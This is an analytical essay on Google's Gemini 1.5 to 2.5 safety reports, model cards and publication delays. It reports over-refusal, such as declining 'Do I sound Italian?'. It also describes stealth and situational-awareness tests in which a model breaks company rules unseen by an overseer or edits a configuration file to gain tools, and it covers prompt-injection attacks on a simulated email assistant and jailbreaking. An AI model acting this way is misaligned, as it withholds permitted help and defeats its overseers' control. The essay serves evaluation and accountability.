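The best-known test of the new context window was the "needle in a haystack", in which the tester hides one short statement in a very long text and asks the model to find it. By Mowshowitz's account, Gemini 1.5 Pro succeeded 99.7% of the time with 1 million tokens and 99.2% with 10 million, a length far beyond what customers could use. Google adapted the test to video, where the needle was text that appeared for one frame, and to audio, where it was a spoken keyword. 1.5 Pro found the keyword every time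 in up to 107 hours of recordings. Google's comparison system, which combined the transcription model Whisper with GPT-4, scored 94.5% on up to 11 hours.

Anyone with access to the model can repeat a test this simple. It is also easy, and Mowshowitz considered it saturated, meaning that good models score too close to 100% for it to distinguish between them. Google included harder tests. One hid 100 needles at once, and another required the model to pick out a particular instance of something, such as the first. Google also wrote 125 multiple-choice questions about public videos 40 to 105 minutes long.

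A year later, Google published results for a later version of 1.5 Pro on harder tests at 1 million tokens. The model scored 47.1% on a set of hard retrieval tasks and 12.1% on a test with eight similar needles. The earlier near-perfect scores showed that 1.5 Pro could find an odd sentence almost anywhere in a million tokens, but the later results suggest it would have struggled to keep track of many similar clauses in legal documents.

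The most ambitious test concerned Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language*, a separate paper, introduced the test, in which a model receives several hundred pages of reference material on Kalamang and then has to translate. The models tested in that paper performed worse than humans. Pichai and Hassabis claimed that 1.5 Pro, with a grammar manual in its prompt, learned to translate from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material.

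Mowshowitz noticed that, in Google's results, the second half of the grammar book oddly gave the model almost no help. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2025) then investigated where this kind of ability comes from. They found that almost all the improvement came from the book's parallel examples (sentences printed with their translations) and very little from its explanations of grammar. The results were much the same for Nepali and Guarani. Models can still make impressive use of a book they have never seen, but they seem to use it more as a phrasebook than as a grammar. Outside researchers could examine Google's claim with their own experiments because Google had used a public benchmark.

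### Capability scores as a baseline

Most of the report's other scores are now of historical interest. Epoch AI's *Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024)* ranks the model 4th of the 57 that Epoch was tracking when it was released. It has since fallen to 181st of 248.

Mowshowitz assumed that Google had chosen some tests to make its models look good, but he thought the company was playing fair because it included most of the standard benchmarks, which outsiders could easily run themselves. Google also published some unfavourable results. In one comparison of audio tasks, the older Gemini 1.0 Pro beat both new models, and Google did not explain why. Mowshowitz was less satisfied with the private benchmarks, where readers have to trust the company.

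Old scores remain useful for measuring progress. Google used the 1.5 models as its baseline in 2025:

| Test | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 58.1% | 86.4% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 17.5% | 88.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs, one attempt) | 22.3% | 59.6% |
| 1H-VideoQA (the questions on long videos) | 72.2% | 81.0% |
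| Hard retrieval, 1 million tokens | 47.1% | 69.8% |
| Eight needles, 1 million tokens | 12.1% | 16.4% |

Google ran both models for this comparison rather than copying the 2024 figures. A published score is a good baseline only while the test stays the same. Google also compared later safety scores with those of the 1.5 models, but it had changed some of the automated tests and warned that the new results were not comparable with those in earlier reports.

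### Content safety, attacks and memorization

Google listed eight steps in its safety process, from an impact assessment to the handover to product teams. Mowshowitz thought the steps sensible but asked where the results were for red-teaming, external evaluations, and assurance evaluations, in which staff outside the development team test the model with data that the developers have not seen. Later parts of Google's report contain some of these results.

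Google reported a large fall in toxic output and used automatic classifiers to look for violations of its policies. It also tried to break the models' safeguards under three conditions: the attacker saw only the model's answers, also saw the probabilities behind them, or had full access to the internals of a small Gemini 1.0 model. Mowshowitz considered only one of the improvements, of 51%, meaningful. He added that Pliny the Prompter, a well-known jailbreaker, could still defeat the model's safeguards within an hour.

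Mowshowitz's criticism of the refusal results relied on detail that a single overall refusal rate would have hidden. Google reported refusals separately for two kinds of questions about images. The model could answer "grounded" questions from the image and the prompt, but ideally it should refuse "ungrounded" ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro made 7% more refusals on the ungrounded questions but 60% more on the grounded ones. Mowshowitz was unsure of the terms, but he concluded that the model had gained many false refusals and only a few correct ones. The definition Google gave in 2025 supports his reading.

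Google tested the models against prompt injection and reported that they were highly vulnerable. It used handwritten templates and a genetic algorithm, which keeps varying its attempts and builds on the ones that work best. Mowshowitz credited Google with admitting how much work remained, and pointed out that the weakness was serious for a model that people would connect to their email.

Google also measured memorization, a model's tendency to reproduce its training data, which may include personal information or copyrighted text. It used the same method again in 2025 and described it in detail. Testers give the model 50 tokens from a training document and compare its continuation with the next 50. The passage counts as memorized exactly if every token matches, and approximately if the two differ by no more than 10%. For Gemini 1.5, approximate copies outnumbered exact ones by about 14 to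 one.

A second test used a known attack, in which the prompt repeats one token so many times that the model starts to produce unrelated text. Mowshowitz wrote that this yielded training data from Gemini 1.5 at a rate of about 0.17%, and that most of it was generic and harmless. For the Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 models, Google reported that training data made up roughly 0.2% of the unrelated text. If Google counted in the same way both times, the attack worked about as well on the newer models, even though ordinary memorization had become much rarer. Outsiders can run the attack, but they would need Google's training data to recognise every copy, so they cannot fully repeat either measurement and must rely almost entirely on the published figures.

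### Dangerous capabilities and external testing

Google had already begun to publish its methods for testing dangerous capabilities. In March, Phuong, Aitchison and Catt (2024) introduced a set of tests in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* and tried them on Gemini models. They found no strong dangerous capabilities but flagged early warning signs.

The Gemini 1.5 report drew on this work. Google tested 1.5 Pro on hacking, finding flaws in code, persuasion, and knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also tested the model for self-proliferation, the ability to acquire resources and spread copies of itself without human help. All the tests used only text, although the model could also take in images, audio and video.

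Mowshowitz found nothing worrying in the results on hacking, code or weapons. On three of the persuasion tests, 1.5 Pro did worse than the older Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The self-proliferation results are harder to interpret. Google had divided each task into milestones, and 1.5 Pro passed 56% of them. It passed every milestone on some tasks but never completed a task from start to finish. Mowshowitz noted that, in theory, the outcome might become more interesting with enough attempts, so the result depends partly on how thorough Google's elicitation was.

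Google gave outside experts several weeks to test a version of 1.5 Pro. They chose their own tests, wrote their own reports and could turn the safety features down or off. Google DeepMind then made the final assessment of how severe their findings were. The testers complained of representational harms, such as worse results for some groups of people. They found nothing important on weapons and only marginal gains in hacking. Mowshowitz found little more than this in Google's account, but he still judged the testing robust for a model no more capable than others already in use.

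These results came up again in April 2025, when Google published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dataconomy's *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (2025) relayed a complaint about the card from Thomas Woodside, who said Google had last published dangerous capability results in June 2024, for a model announced in February 2024. That model must be Gemini 1.5 Pro. June is probably slightly late, because the results are in the expanded report, which Google put on its server in May. Google did not label the report's versions, so Woodside may have used the date of a later copy.

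His larger point, that Google had then published no such results for most of a year, seems to hold for reports on particular models. In April 2025, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) still described a report on dangerous capability evaluations as "coming soon". The gap may have been shorter if research papers count, since Google credits one of its newer hacking benchmarks to a 2025 paper by Rodriguez and colleagues. But a paper on how to test models is a poor substitute for a report on a released model, because the people who use that model need to know how it performed.

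## Gemini 2.0: a generation without a report of its own

Google released Gemini 2.0 during that gap. The first model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, came out on 11 December 2024 labelled "experimental", and people could try it for free in Google's app and developer tools. Google's first document about it, a six-page model card, is dated 15 April 2025. Google never published a technical report on Gemini 2.0 alone. In June 2025 it covered two Gemini 2.0 models in a report named after their successor, Gemini 2.5.

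### The record by date

| Date | Event | Days after first release |
|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2024 | Google releases 2.0 Flash as an experimental model | 0 |
| Early 2025 | Google makes 2.0 Flash generally available | – |
| February 2025 | Google releases 2.0 Pro, a larger model, as an experimental model | – |
| 25 March 2025 | Google releases 2.5 Pro as an experimental model | 104 |
| 10 April 2025 | Card for 2.0 Flash-Lite, a cheaper model | 120 |
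| 15 April 2025 | Card for 2.0 Flash | 125 |
| 17 June 2025 | Shared report on the 2.0 and 2.5 models | 188 |

The last date is a close estimate. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash became generally available on 17 June (Doshi, 2025, *We’re expanding our Gemini 2.5 family of models*). The shared report uses leaderboard data from 16 June, so the figure of 188 days can be at most one day too high.

The April model card for 2.0 Flash was probably the first, because Google labeled its date "published" and used "updated" on a revised card for another model in May. It is less clear whether the Flash-Lite card had an earlier version, because the date Google DeepMind lists could be that of its first publication or its latest revision.

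If the dates listed on the model cards are the original ones, Google published its first card for Gemini 2.0 after it had already released Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported on 9 April that 2.5 Pro had come out without a card. Google had told Nolan and Kahn a week earlier that model cards were "forthcoming", and its cards for 2.0 Flash-Lite, 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro are dated from 10 to 16 April. Criticism of the 2.5 release may well have led Google to publish the 2.0 cards sooner, though the timing is the only evidence for this.

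Google published much less on 2.0 Pro. Google DeepMind lists no model card for it and explains in a footnote that the model was only ever experimental. The shared report has one paragraph on it. There Google describes it as the best Gemini model at the time for coding and world knowledge, with a context window of 2 million tokens, and refers readers to blog posts. The main benchmark table omits it. Its scores on some dangerous capability tests appear for comparison in charts about 2.5 Pro.

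Google documented Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite late, in a report named for their successor, and barely documented 2.0 Pro.

### The April card

Google's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Model Card* (2025) roughly follows the form that Google researchers proposed six years earlier. It describes the model's inputs and outputs, training data, hardware, intended uses, limitations and safety. The description of the training data lists broad types, such as public web documents, code and video, but gives no quantities. It is about as long as the passage on the advantages of Google's own chips.

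The benchmark table is more informative. It shows 2.0 Flash beating 1.5 Flash on 12 of 13 tests and the larger 1.5 Pro on 10. Google recommended 2.0 Flash as an upgrade for users of either model.

Google reported the results of five automated safety tests as changes from 1.5 Pro. The model broke content rules slightly less often in text and slightly more often when it answered questions about images. Its tone improved a little, and its ability to follow instructions while staying safe did not change. Google named over-refusal as a main weakness and gave the example that the model sometimes declined to answer "Do I sound Italian?"

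Google also said it had run tests under its Frontier Safety Framework before release, but the card does not include the results, so readers could not learn whether 2.0 Flash had crossed an alert threshold. The card also does not mention external testing or give any results on prompt injection. The missing prompt injection results matter because Google presented the 2.0 models as the basis for "a new era of agentic systems", and such systems are the most exposed to these attacks.

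In the card, Google promised to publish one detailed technical report for each model family, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities at regular intervals. It wrote that the cards "are accompanied by" the technical report, although no report on Gemini 2.0 existed yet.

### Google's explanation

Dataconomy reported in April 2025 that Google publishes technical reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage. This rule explains why 2.0 Pro had no report. It also explains why 2.0 Flash had none in its first weeks, but not why it still had none in the months after Google made it generally available.

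Those months without a report are consistent with the promise of one report per family if Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 count as one family. On 16 April, the day after the 2.0 Flash model card, Google described 2.5 Pro as "the next iteration in the Gemini 2.0 series" and scheduled the next technical report for after the general release of the 2.5 models. In June it referred to a single "Gemini 2.X" family. The explanation is consistent, but it lets Google postpone a report by adding models to the family, which makes users of the earliest model wait longest.

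It was also a change from 2024, when Google had published the Gemini 1.5 report while 1.5 Pro was still in a private preview.

The model was also more capable than the label "experimental" suggested. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash (Dec 2024)* ranks it second of the 94 models Epoch was tracking when it was released. It scored 135 on Epoch's capability index, behind an OpenAI model from September 2024 that scored 136.

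Whether Google's 2023 White House commitment required it to publish a report depends on the meaning of "current industry frontier", which is ambiguous. Gemini 2.0 Flash was almost certainly more powerful than the models named as examples in July 2023, but it fell slightly short of the frontier if that means the best model on the day of release. The case for a report is stronger under the Seoul commitments, which also cover models that only match the best.

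### What the public learned in June

The shared report gave users of 2.0 Flash a considerably different picture from the card:

| Subject | April card | June report |
|---|---|---|
| Policy violations, English text | 1.0% fewer than 1.5 Pro | 12.7% fewer than 1.5 Flash |
| Policy violations, other languages | 1.0% fewer | 7.8% fewer |
| Policy violations, questions about images | 1.5% more | 5.2% more |
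| Helpfulness and instruction following | No change | 13.2% lower |
| Prompt injection, three attack methods | No result | Success in 67.2%, 68.0% and 98.4% of scenarios |
| Long-context test at 1 million tokens | 70.5%, against 71.9% for 1.5 Flash | 7.6% on a harder test, against 36.7% |

The two columns are not directly comparable because Google changed the baseline from 1.5 Pro to 1.5 Flash, updated the text tests, and did not specify in June whether the changes were relative or in percentage points. But the June figures show a trade-off that the April card does not. Google wrote that the 2.0 models were substantially safer than the 1.5 models but refused a wide variety of harmless requests. Some of the fall in violations probably came from these refusals, since a model that answers less often has fewer chances to break a rule. Flash-Lite shows the same pattern more strongly, with falls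 of 14.3% in English violations and 19.7% in helpfulness.

Another test, in which Google used other models to attack 2.0 Flash automatically, gave a more favourable result. The attacks produced dangerous content in 25.2% of cases, compared with 38.3% for 1.5 Flash. Failures of helpfulness also fell slightly, from 9.5% to 8.1%. The model therefore seems to have become safer not only because it refuses more, although the tests gave conflicting results on whether it became less helpful.

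The prompt-injection results mattered most in practice. Google simulated an assistant that could read and send a user's email, and measured how often a hostile message made it leak a passport number. Against 2.0 Flash, one attack method succeeded in 98.4% of 500 scenarios, 16.2 percentage points more than against 1.5 Flash. The success rates of the other two methods fell by 28.2 and 17.2 points, but each still succeeded about two-thirds of the time. Google explained that a more capable model also gives attackers more to exploit. Google thought Flash-Lite resisted two of the methods better because it was less capable, not because it was better defended.

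A company connecting 2.0 Flash to its staff's email in February 2025 would have wanted those figures. Specialists may have seen some of them shortly before June, in a white paper Google released on its defences. By then Google had also trained the 2.5 models to resist such attacks.

Customers who used 1.5 Pro to search very long documents could have ended up with a worse tool if they followed the April card's advice to upgrade. On a hard retrieval test at 1 million tokens, 2.0 Flash scored 7.6%, while 1.5 Pro, the model it was supposed to improve on, scored 47.1%. 1.5 Flash scored lower than 1.5 Pro but still far above 2.0 Flash. Flash-Lite also scored exactly 7.6%, which may point to a limit in the test set-up, but 2.0 Flash did worse than 1.5 Flash on the same test with shorter texts too, at 58.0% against 67.3%.

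In its tests for unfair bias, Google found that the 2.0 and 2.5 models made fewer unfounded guesses about people in photographs. However, they refused unevenly and tended to make such guesses more often about people with lighter skin.

Google also disclosed that its external safety testing programme had not examined any Flash model, including 2.0 Flash, the 2.0 model it brought to general release. The programme focuses on the most capable models with the largest jumps in ability, so outside groups tested 2.0 Pro and 2.5 Pro. Google described the findings on 2.5 Pro but gave no separate account of those on 2.0 Pro.

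It is unclear how much of this Google knew in December. The benchmark scores in the report come from a later, stable version of 2.0 Flash, and the safety tables give no test dates. Google may have held some results for six months and obtained others shortly before publication.

### The safety argument that rested on Gemini 2.0

The missing dangerous capability results also affected the case for the next model. In the 9 May version of its card for 2.5 Pro, Google cited its tests of Gemini 2.0 as a reason to expect that the 2.5 models would stay below every critical capability level (CCL). With the implied steps filled in, the argument is:

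- Gemini 2.0 stayed below the alert threshold for each CCL.
- Google sets each alert threshold so far below the CCL that a model developed before the next regular round of tests will not cover the distance.
- Google developed Gemini 2.5 before the next regular round.
- Gemini 2.5 was therefore unlikely to reach a CCL.

This relies on what Google calls the approximate continuity assumption, that abilities grow gradually enough between rounds of tests to stay within the safety margin. Suppose a capability could be measured on one scale, with the alert threshold at *A* and the CCL at *C*. If the old model scores below *A* and the new model gains no more than *C* − *A*, the new model must score below *C*. Progress can be uneven, as long as no gain between rounds exceeds the margin. In practice there is no such scale. Google combines several hacking tests, for example, and relies partly on experts'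 judgment in biology, so it can only estimate the margin and the gain.

The approach is sensible in principle, because developers revise their models often and running a full set of dangerous capability tests on each revision would take a lot of work. Google also tests outside the regular schedule when it sees an exceptional jump in ability.

The assumption was hard to defend for the move from 2.0 to 2.5, because the 2.5 models reason at length before they answer, which 2.0 Flash did only in an experimental version. Google reports that 2.5 Flash scored 72.0% on a mathematics competition, up from 29.7% for 2.0 Flash, and 48.9% on a set of software repairs, up from 21.4%. Gains this large are a reason to test the new model directly, even though benchmark scores don't measure danger.

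Gemini 2.5 Pro reached no CCL in Google's tests, so the earlier conclusion held. It did cross the alert threshold for one cybersecurity level, which concerns help that would cut the cost of a high-impact attack to a tenth or less. The margin between the alert threshold and the CCL is there to catch such models, so this result counts in favour of the method. But Google could no longer use the same argument about cybersecurity for its next model.

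When Google released 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March, it had not published a model card or report with dangerous capability results for Gemini 2.0. Outsiders therefore could not check that the older models had stayed below the alert thresholds. They could not check the margin either, because Google keeps the thresholds internal. They could compare benchmark scores to estimate roughly how fast the models were improving, but that did not help without a starting point.

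The May card supplied part of the missing evidence by comparing 2.5 Pro with 2.0 Pro in charts of hacking and biology tests. The comparison has several weaknesses:

- In the June version of one hacking test, Google left out five challenges for 2.0 Pro. It also gave 2.5 Pro 30 to 50 attempts at each challenge and the other models 10 to 30. One success was enough to count a challenge as solved, so the older model's score may be too low.
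- In biology and related fields, Google judged that 2.5 Pro gave more detailed answers than 2.0. But it added that people could already have got many of the same ideas from Gemini 2.0, sometimes with a single prompt. The older model had then been public for months.
- Google had improved its tests of stealth and situational awareness so much since it evaluated Gemini 2.0 that it considered the results incomparable. The card gives no figures for the older model.

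Google also reported, in a footnote to the May card, that 1.5 Pro now scored much higher on the hacking tests than in the Gemini 1.5 report, probably because of later fine-tuning and better software around the model. The safety margin therefore has to cover improvements in elicitation as well as the next model's gains. In the May card, Google assumed that models developed before the next tests "will not" reach a CCL. The June report more cautiously calls that outcome "unlikely".

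It is uncertain how much Google relied on this argument when it released 2.5 Pro. Its spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that testing before the release included development and assurance evaluations, but did not mention dangerous capability tests. The card of 16 April lists tests under the Frontier Safety Framework among the work done "prior to release". In the May version, Google moved these tests to a separate section and dropped "prior to release" from its description of the testing. This does not prove that Google ran the direct tests after the release, but if it did, the unpublished results for Gemini 2.0 were a large part of the case that 2.5 Pro was safe to release.

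Google used the same kind of argument again in May for an updated version of 2.5 Pro. It inferred from the March version that the update was unlikely to reach most of the CCLs, and repeated only some of the tests in cybersecurity, where the March version had crossed the alert threshold. This time Google included the March results in the same card, so readers could at least see the evidence for the inference.

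## Gemini 2.5: the model first, the card and the report later

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card. Over the next twelve weeks, it published a short card, then an expanded one, and finally a full technical report. Some of the results changed from one document to the next.

| Date in 2025 | Event | Days after release |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Google releases 2.5 Pro as an experimental model | 0 |
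| 16 April | Short model card | 22 |
| 28 April | Expanded card with dangerous capability results | 34 |
| 6 May | Google releases an updated preview | 42 |
| 9 May | Revised card covering both versions | 45 |
| 17 June | General availability and technical report | 84 |

TIME reported that Google expanded the card on 28 April with a 17-page document on specific evaluations. The revision of 9 May is consistent with this date. Google corrected its results on AI research in that revision, so it must already have published some. It also labelled most of the revision's additions as updates, but the main finding on cyberattacks has no such label. The public therefore probably learned on 28 April that 2.5 Pro had crossed an alert threshold.

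Google documented the May preview much faster. Kilpatrick (2025) announced in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* that Google was releasing it a couple of weeks early so developers could start using it. Google published the revised card three days later.

### The April card

Google's card of 16 April gave the broad types of training data, the hardware, the intended uses and a table of benchmark scores. The model had the best single-attempt score in the table on a set of difficult science questions, at 84.0%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat it on software repairs, by 70.3% to 63.8%.

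Google reported its safety results as five changes relative to Gemini 1.5 Pro. The new model broke content rules less often in all three tests that measured this, had a better tone, and followed instructions better while staying safe. Google named over-refusal and a sometimes "preachy" tone as the main safety limitations.

Google also listed human red-teaming, automated red-teaming and tests for dangerous capabilities under its Frontier Safety Framework, but gave no results for any of them. The card does not mention outside testers.

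In the May version of the card, Google dropped its promise of a separate report on dangerous capabilities and included a long section on the subject, which seems to have replaced that report.

### The dangerous capability tests

Google tested 2.5 Pro against seven critical capability levels (CCLs) covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, AI research and deception. It used version 2.0 of its framework, which Google DeepMind issued on 4 February 2025. The model reached none of the seven levels, but it crossed the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1, which concerns making high-impact attacks cheaper.

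| Test | March model, in the May card | June report |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges solved: easy, medium, hard | 75 of 76, 10 of 13, 1 of 13 | 74 of 76, 11 of 13, 1 of 13 |
| Key hacking skills: easy, medium, hard | 6 of 8, 11 of 28, 4 of 12 | 7 of 8, 14 of 28, 6 of 12 |
| AI research tasks | Average score of 0.73, where 1 is a good human solution | Best runs scored 50% to 125% of the best expert solutions |
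| Stealth | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Situational awareness | 2 of 11 | 2 of 11 |

In the hacking challenges, the model has to break into a simulated server and find a hidden piece of information. Google rates a challenge easy if it suits a college student, medium if it suits a graduate student and hard if it suits an experienced professional. A model that fails these challenges could not carry out whole attacks by itself, an ability covered by a separate level, Cyber Autonomy Level 1. But it might still save a human attacker a lot of time on work the challenges do not cover.

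Google therefore built a second test for the uplift level. It studied real attacks and identified four skills they require: researching a target, writing hacking tools, using existing tools, and staying hidden during and after an attack. It then matched challenges from an outside supplier to these skills. If a model can automate part of this work, an attacker may need fewer people or less money.

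The March model solved 21 of the 48 challenges in this second test, and the May preview solved 22. In June, Google reported 27, including half of the hard ones, and called the result on the hard challenges surprising. Some of the gain may come from a change in the testing rather than in the model. Google allowed 30 to 50 attempts at each challenge for the June result, but the May card does not give the number of attempts, so readers cannot tell whether Google had allowed as many before.

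Google's reasoning changed only slightly. In May it concluded that the model had not reached the uplift level partly because it struggled with "most" of the hard challenges. In June, when the model had solved half of them, Google wrote "many" instead. The conclusion may well be correct, but outsiders cannot judge how far below the level the model was without knowing Google's internal thresholds.

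The most important safety finding about 2.5 Pro was that it crossed the alert threshold. Google thought a revision in the next few months might reach the CCL, so it tested more often and sped up its work on safeguards. The finding was mainly a warning about later models, so publishing it late probably put few users of 2.5 Pro in danger, but it gave governments and companies that defend against cyberattacks about a month less to prepare.

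Google tested the model's AI research ability on five of the seven machine learning problems in RE-Bench, each of which takes a skilled person several hours. It left out the other two, which need internet access. In one of the five, the model must make a program that fine-tunes another model run faster without changing the program's result.

The normalised score compares the model's solution with a poor but valid starting solution and a good one written by a person. If their raw scores are *y*, *s* and *r* respectively, the normalised score is (*y* − *s*) / (*r* − *s*). A normalised score of 0 means no improvement on the starting solution, and 1 means the model matched the good solution.

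In the May card, Google reported an average score of 0.73 but also wrote that the model achieved roughly 10–30% of expert performance. These figures are hard to reconcile. Google had just recalculated the results using the method of METR, which created the benchmark, and may have corrected the table and chart but left an older sentence in place.

The June report gives more detail. Google allowed the model 32 hours of work on each problem, as either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours. For most problems, Google then estimated the best score from such a set of runs. On two of the five problems, the model's best solution beat the best expert solution.

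This result did not cross the alert threshold, because Google had set it above human performance. Google argued that the problems are short and need little background knowledge, so AI systems should match people on them long before they can do a researcher's whole job. That argument is sensible, but in May Google had relied on a different one, that the model was "still far from matching human performance". A reader of the May card could reasonably have expected an alert once a model beat the experts.

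Google had no dedicated test for a second research level, at which a model would substantially speed up AI progress, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. Google inferred from RE-Bench that the model had "likely" not reached this level.

**Deception.** Two CCLs concern a model that could undermine human control. Google tests two abilities that such a model would need, stealth and situational awareness. In one stealth challenge, the model handles customer support requests and can complete more of them by breaking the company's rules, but it must do so without an overseer noticing. Situational awareness is the model's ability to understand and use facts about its own setting. For example, the model may need to change a configuration file to give itself access to more tools.

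The model did about as well as people on two of the five stealth challenges. It was much weaker at situational awareness, where it failed all 50 attempts at eight of the eleven challenges. Its best result was on the challenge about access to tools, for which Google reported a success rate of 46% in May and 42% in June.

Google concluded in the June report that no version of 2.5 Pro up to 17 June had reached a CCL, but it ran the report's tests on the March version. It evidently assumed that later versions had not become much more capable of deception. That may be true, but people who used the final model were relying on tests of an earlier one.

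Google's weapons tests combined multiple-choice questions on biology and chemistry with open-ended questions, for which experts judged the answers. Google ran each multiple-choice test 100 times with the answers in a different order, so that a preference for, say, the first answer would not affect the score. 2.5 Pro did better than earlier Gemini models on every multiple-choice test. The open-ended questions covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Google left open-ended testing on chemical weapons to outside testers. The experts thought the model's answers were detailed and accurate but did not consistently help with the steps that are hardest for an attacker.

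### What the June report added

The technical report's main addition on safety was an account of external testing. The expanded card's section on weapons mentions outside testers but gives only Google's own results.

The outside groups, which Google paid, had several weeks with the preview of 6 May, on much the same terms as the testers of Gemini 1.5. The report gives these findings:

- On autonomy, one group tested whether the model would deceive its users, scheme or sabotage other models. It found the model about as capable of scheming as others it had evaluated, and not capable enough to cause catastrophic harm.
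- On cyberattacks, testers used simulated company networks and found a marked improvement over Gemini 1.5 Pro.
- On chemical and biological weapons, a team of experts played attackers and used the model to plan an operation. The model often gave accurate information, but the steps were too general to enable an attack.
- On radiological and nuclear weapons, the answers were accurate but lacked the technical detail that an attacker would need.
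- On harm to society, testers examined radicalisation and threats to democracy. Google described the tests but not the results.

These findings broadly agree with Google's own, which makes both more credible. But the summaries contain no scores and do not name the groups, so a reader cannot compare the results or look up the testers' record. The groups also did not test the final model. The version they used came out six weeks after the first release, so these tests can hardly have informed Google's decision to release the model in March.

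Google also published its first prompt injection results for 2.5 Pro. In the simulated email assistant, the three attack methods succeeded in 61.4%, 63.8% and 30.8% of scenarios. These rates were 36 to 57 percentage points lower than for 1.5 Pro, but two methods still succeeded in most scenarios. Google's automated attacks got 2.5 Pro to produce dangerous content in 24.3% of cases, compared with 43.5% for 1.5 Pro.

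The introduction to the first version of the report does not mention the CCLs. In a later version, Google added to the introduction that 2.5 Pro had become significantly more capable in some of the areas the CCLs cover but had reached no CCL. Readers who stop before the safety section can now see that conclusion.

### How the image-safety result changed

In April, Google reported that 2.5 Pro broke its content rules 4.2% less often than 1.5 Pro when people asked about images. In May it put the improvement of the same March model at only 0.8%. In June it reported that the final model broke the rules 1.8% more often than 1.5 Pro. The other safety results changed too:

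| Change from 1.5 Pro | March model, April card | March model, May card | May preview, May card | Final model, June report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations, text | −3.6% | −7.0% | −8.6% | −0.9% |
| Violations, other languages | −2.1% | −2.1% | −1.9% | −3.5% |
| Violations, images | −4.2% | −0.8% | −2.8% | +1.8% |
| Tone | +5.7% | +5.7% | +7.9% | +18.4% |
| Instruction following | +12.6% | +4.3% | +10.9% | +14.8% |

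The first two columns concern the same model and baseline, so the differences between them come from the tests. Google explained in May that it had improved the automatic grader and changed the test questions, and warned that the new results were not comparable with those in earlier cards. The March model did better on text in the new tests but worse on images and instruction following, so there is no sign that Google changed the tests to improve the model's results.

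Changing the image test moved the result by 3.4 percentage points. The March model's result in May and the final model's result in June differ by only 2.6 points, so another such change could account for the whole difference. Google wrote in June that it had recently updated the two text tests, but did not say this about the image test. If the image test stayed the same after May, the final model really did worse on it than both earlier versions. But Google gave no date for any of the changes, so we can't tell from the figures alone whether it did.

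Other evidence suggests that images were a real weak point. In its assurance evaluations, Google found more violations with images than with other kinds of input, although overall rates were low. In the June report, all three smaller Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 models did worse with images than the 1.5 model Google compared them with.

Google said the 2.5 models did worse because they answer more requests that earlier models would have refused, which gives them more chances to break a rule. Its staff checked the cases where the new models had done worse. They found that most were either mistakes by the automatic grader or not serious, and that the problems mainly involved sexually suggestive or hateful material in creative writing. This is plausible because the final model was also much better at following instructions, but outsiders cannot check it because Google published neither examples nor the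 number of cases in each group.

The underlying violation rates are also missing. An increase of 1.8 points would matter much more if 1.5 Pro broke the rules in 1% of cases than if it did so in 30%. In April and May, Google said the changes were absolute, so the April result implies that 1.5 Pro broke the image rules in at least 4.2% of that test.

The May card shows a better way to handle a change of tests. Google gave results for both the March model and the May preview on the new tests, so readers could see that the preview had improved on images. Google left the earlier versions out of the June table, so readers could not use it to check whether the final model had become worse.

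### Complaints and replies

Fortune asked Google in early April whether it had submitted 2.5 Pro to the AI safety institutes of the UK or US governments. Nolan and Kahn reported that the company did not answer. Google had given earlier Gemini models to the UK institute.

Google's main defence at this stage was that the model was still experimental. According to TIME, Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch on 3 April that such releases let Google collect feedback in a limited way before the production launch, when it would publish a card. But this release was not limited, because Google had already opened the model to all of its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions. It said on X that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap".

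Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the April card "meager" and described a "race to the bottom" on safety and transparency, according to Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. Google replied that any suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate".

Bankston offered two explanations for the missing results. Google might not have finished its safety tests, or it might have adopted a policy of withholding the results until the model was available to all users. Google published its dangerous capability results in April and May, while the model was still a preview, which does not fit the second explanation. The first remains possible. Google could have run the remaining tests between 16 and 28 April, but it could equally have spent those days writing up finished tests.

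Bankston also worried that Google's plan to publish one full report per model family might mean it stopped reporting on specialised versions, which can behave very differently from the original. Google's treatment of Deep Think, a version of 2.5 Pro for harder reasoning problems, is some reassurance. SecurityBrief quoted Google as saying it was "taking extra time to conduct more frontier safety evaluations" and giving the model to trusted testers before a wide release. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) is dated 1 August.

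The dispute reached British politics on 29 August, when a campaign group published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. TIME counted 60 members of the UK's parliaments and assemblies among the signatories, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, and the list has since grown to 63. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) accuses the company of failing to honour the Seoul commitments and asks it to do three things:

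- define "deployment" so that it includes any model the public can use;
- publish a timeline for releasing safety reports on all future models;
- state for each release which governments and independent groups tested the model, and when.

Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its commitments, including those from Seoul, and that the UK's AISI and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5. It told TIME that the other testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. However, Google said it had shared the model with AISI only after the release on 25 March.

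This answered the question Fortune had asked almost five months earlier. It also weakened Google's defence. Google's statement described outside checks as "part of our development process", which is accurate if development continued until June, but a reader could easily take this to mean that AISI had examined the model before the public could use it.

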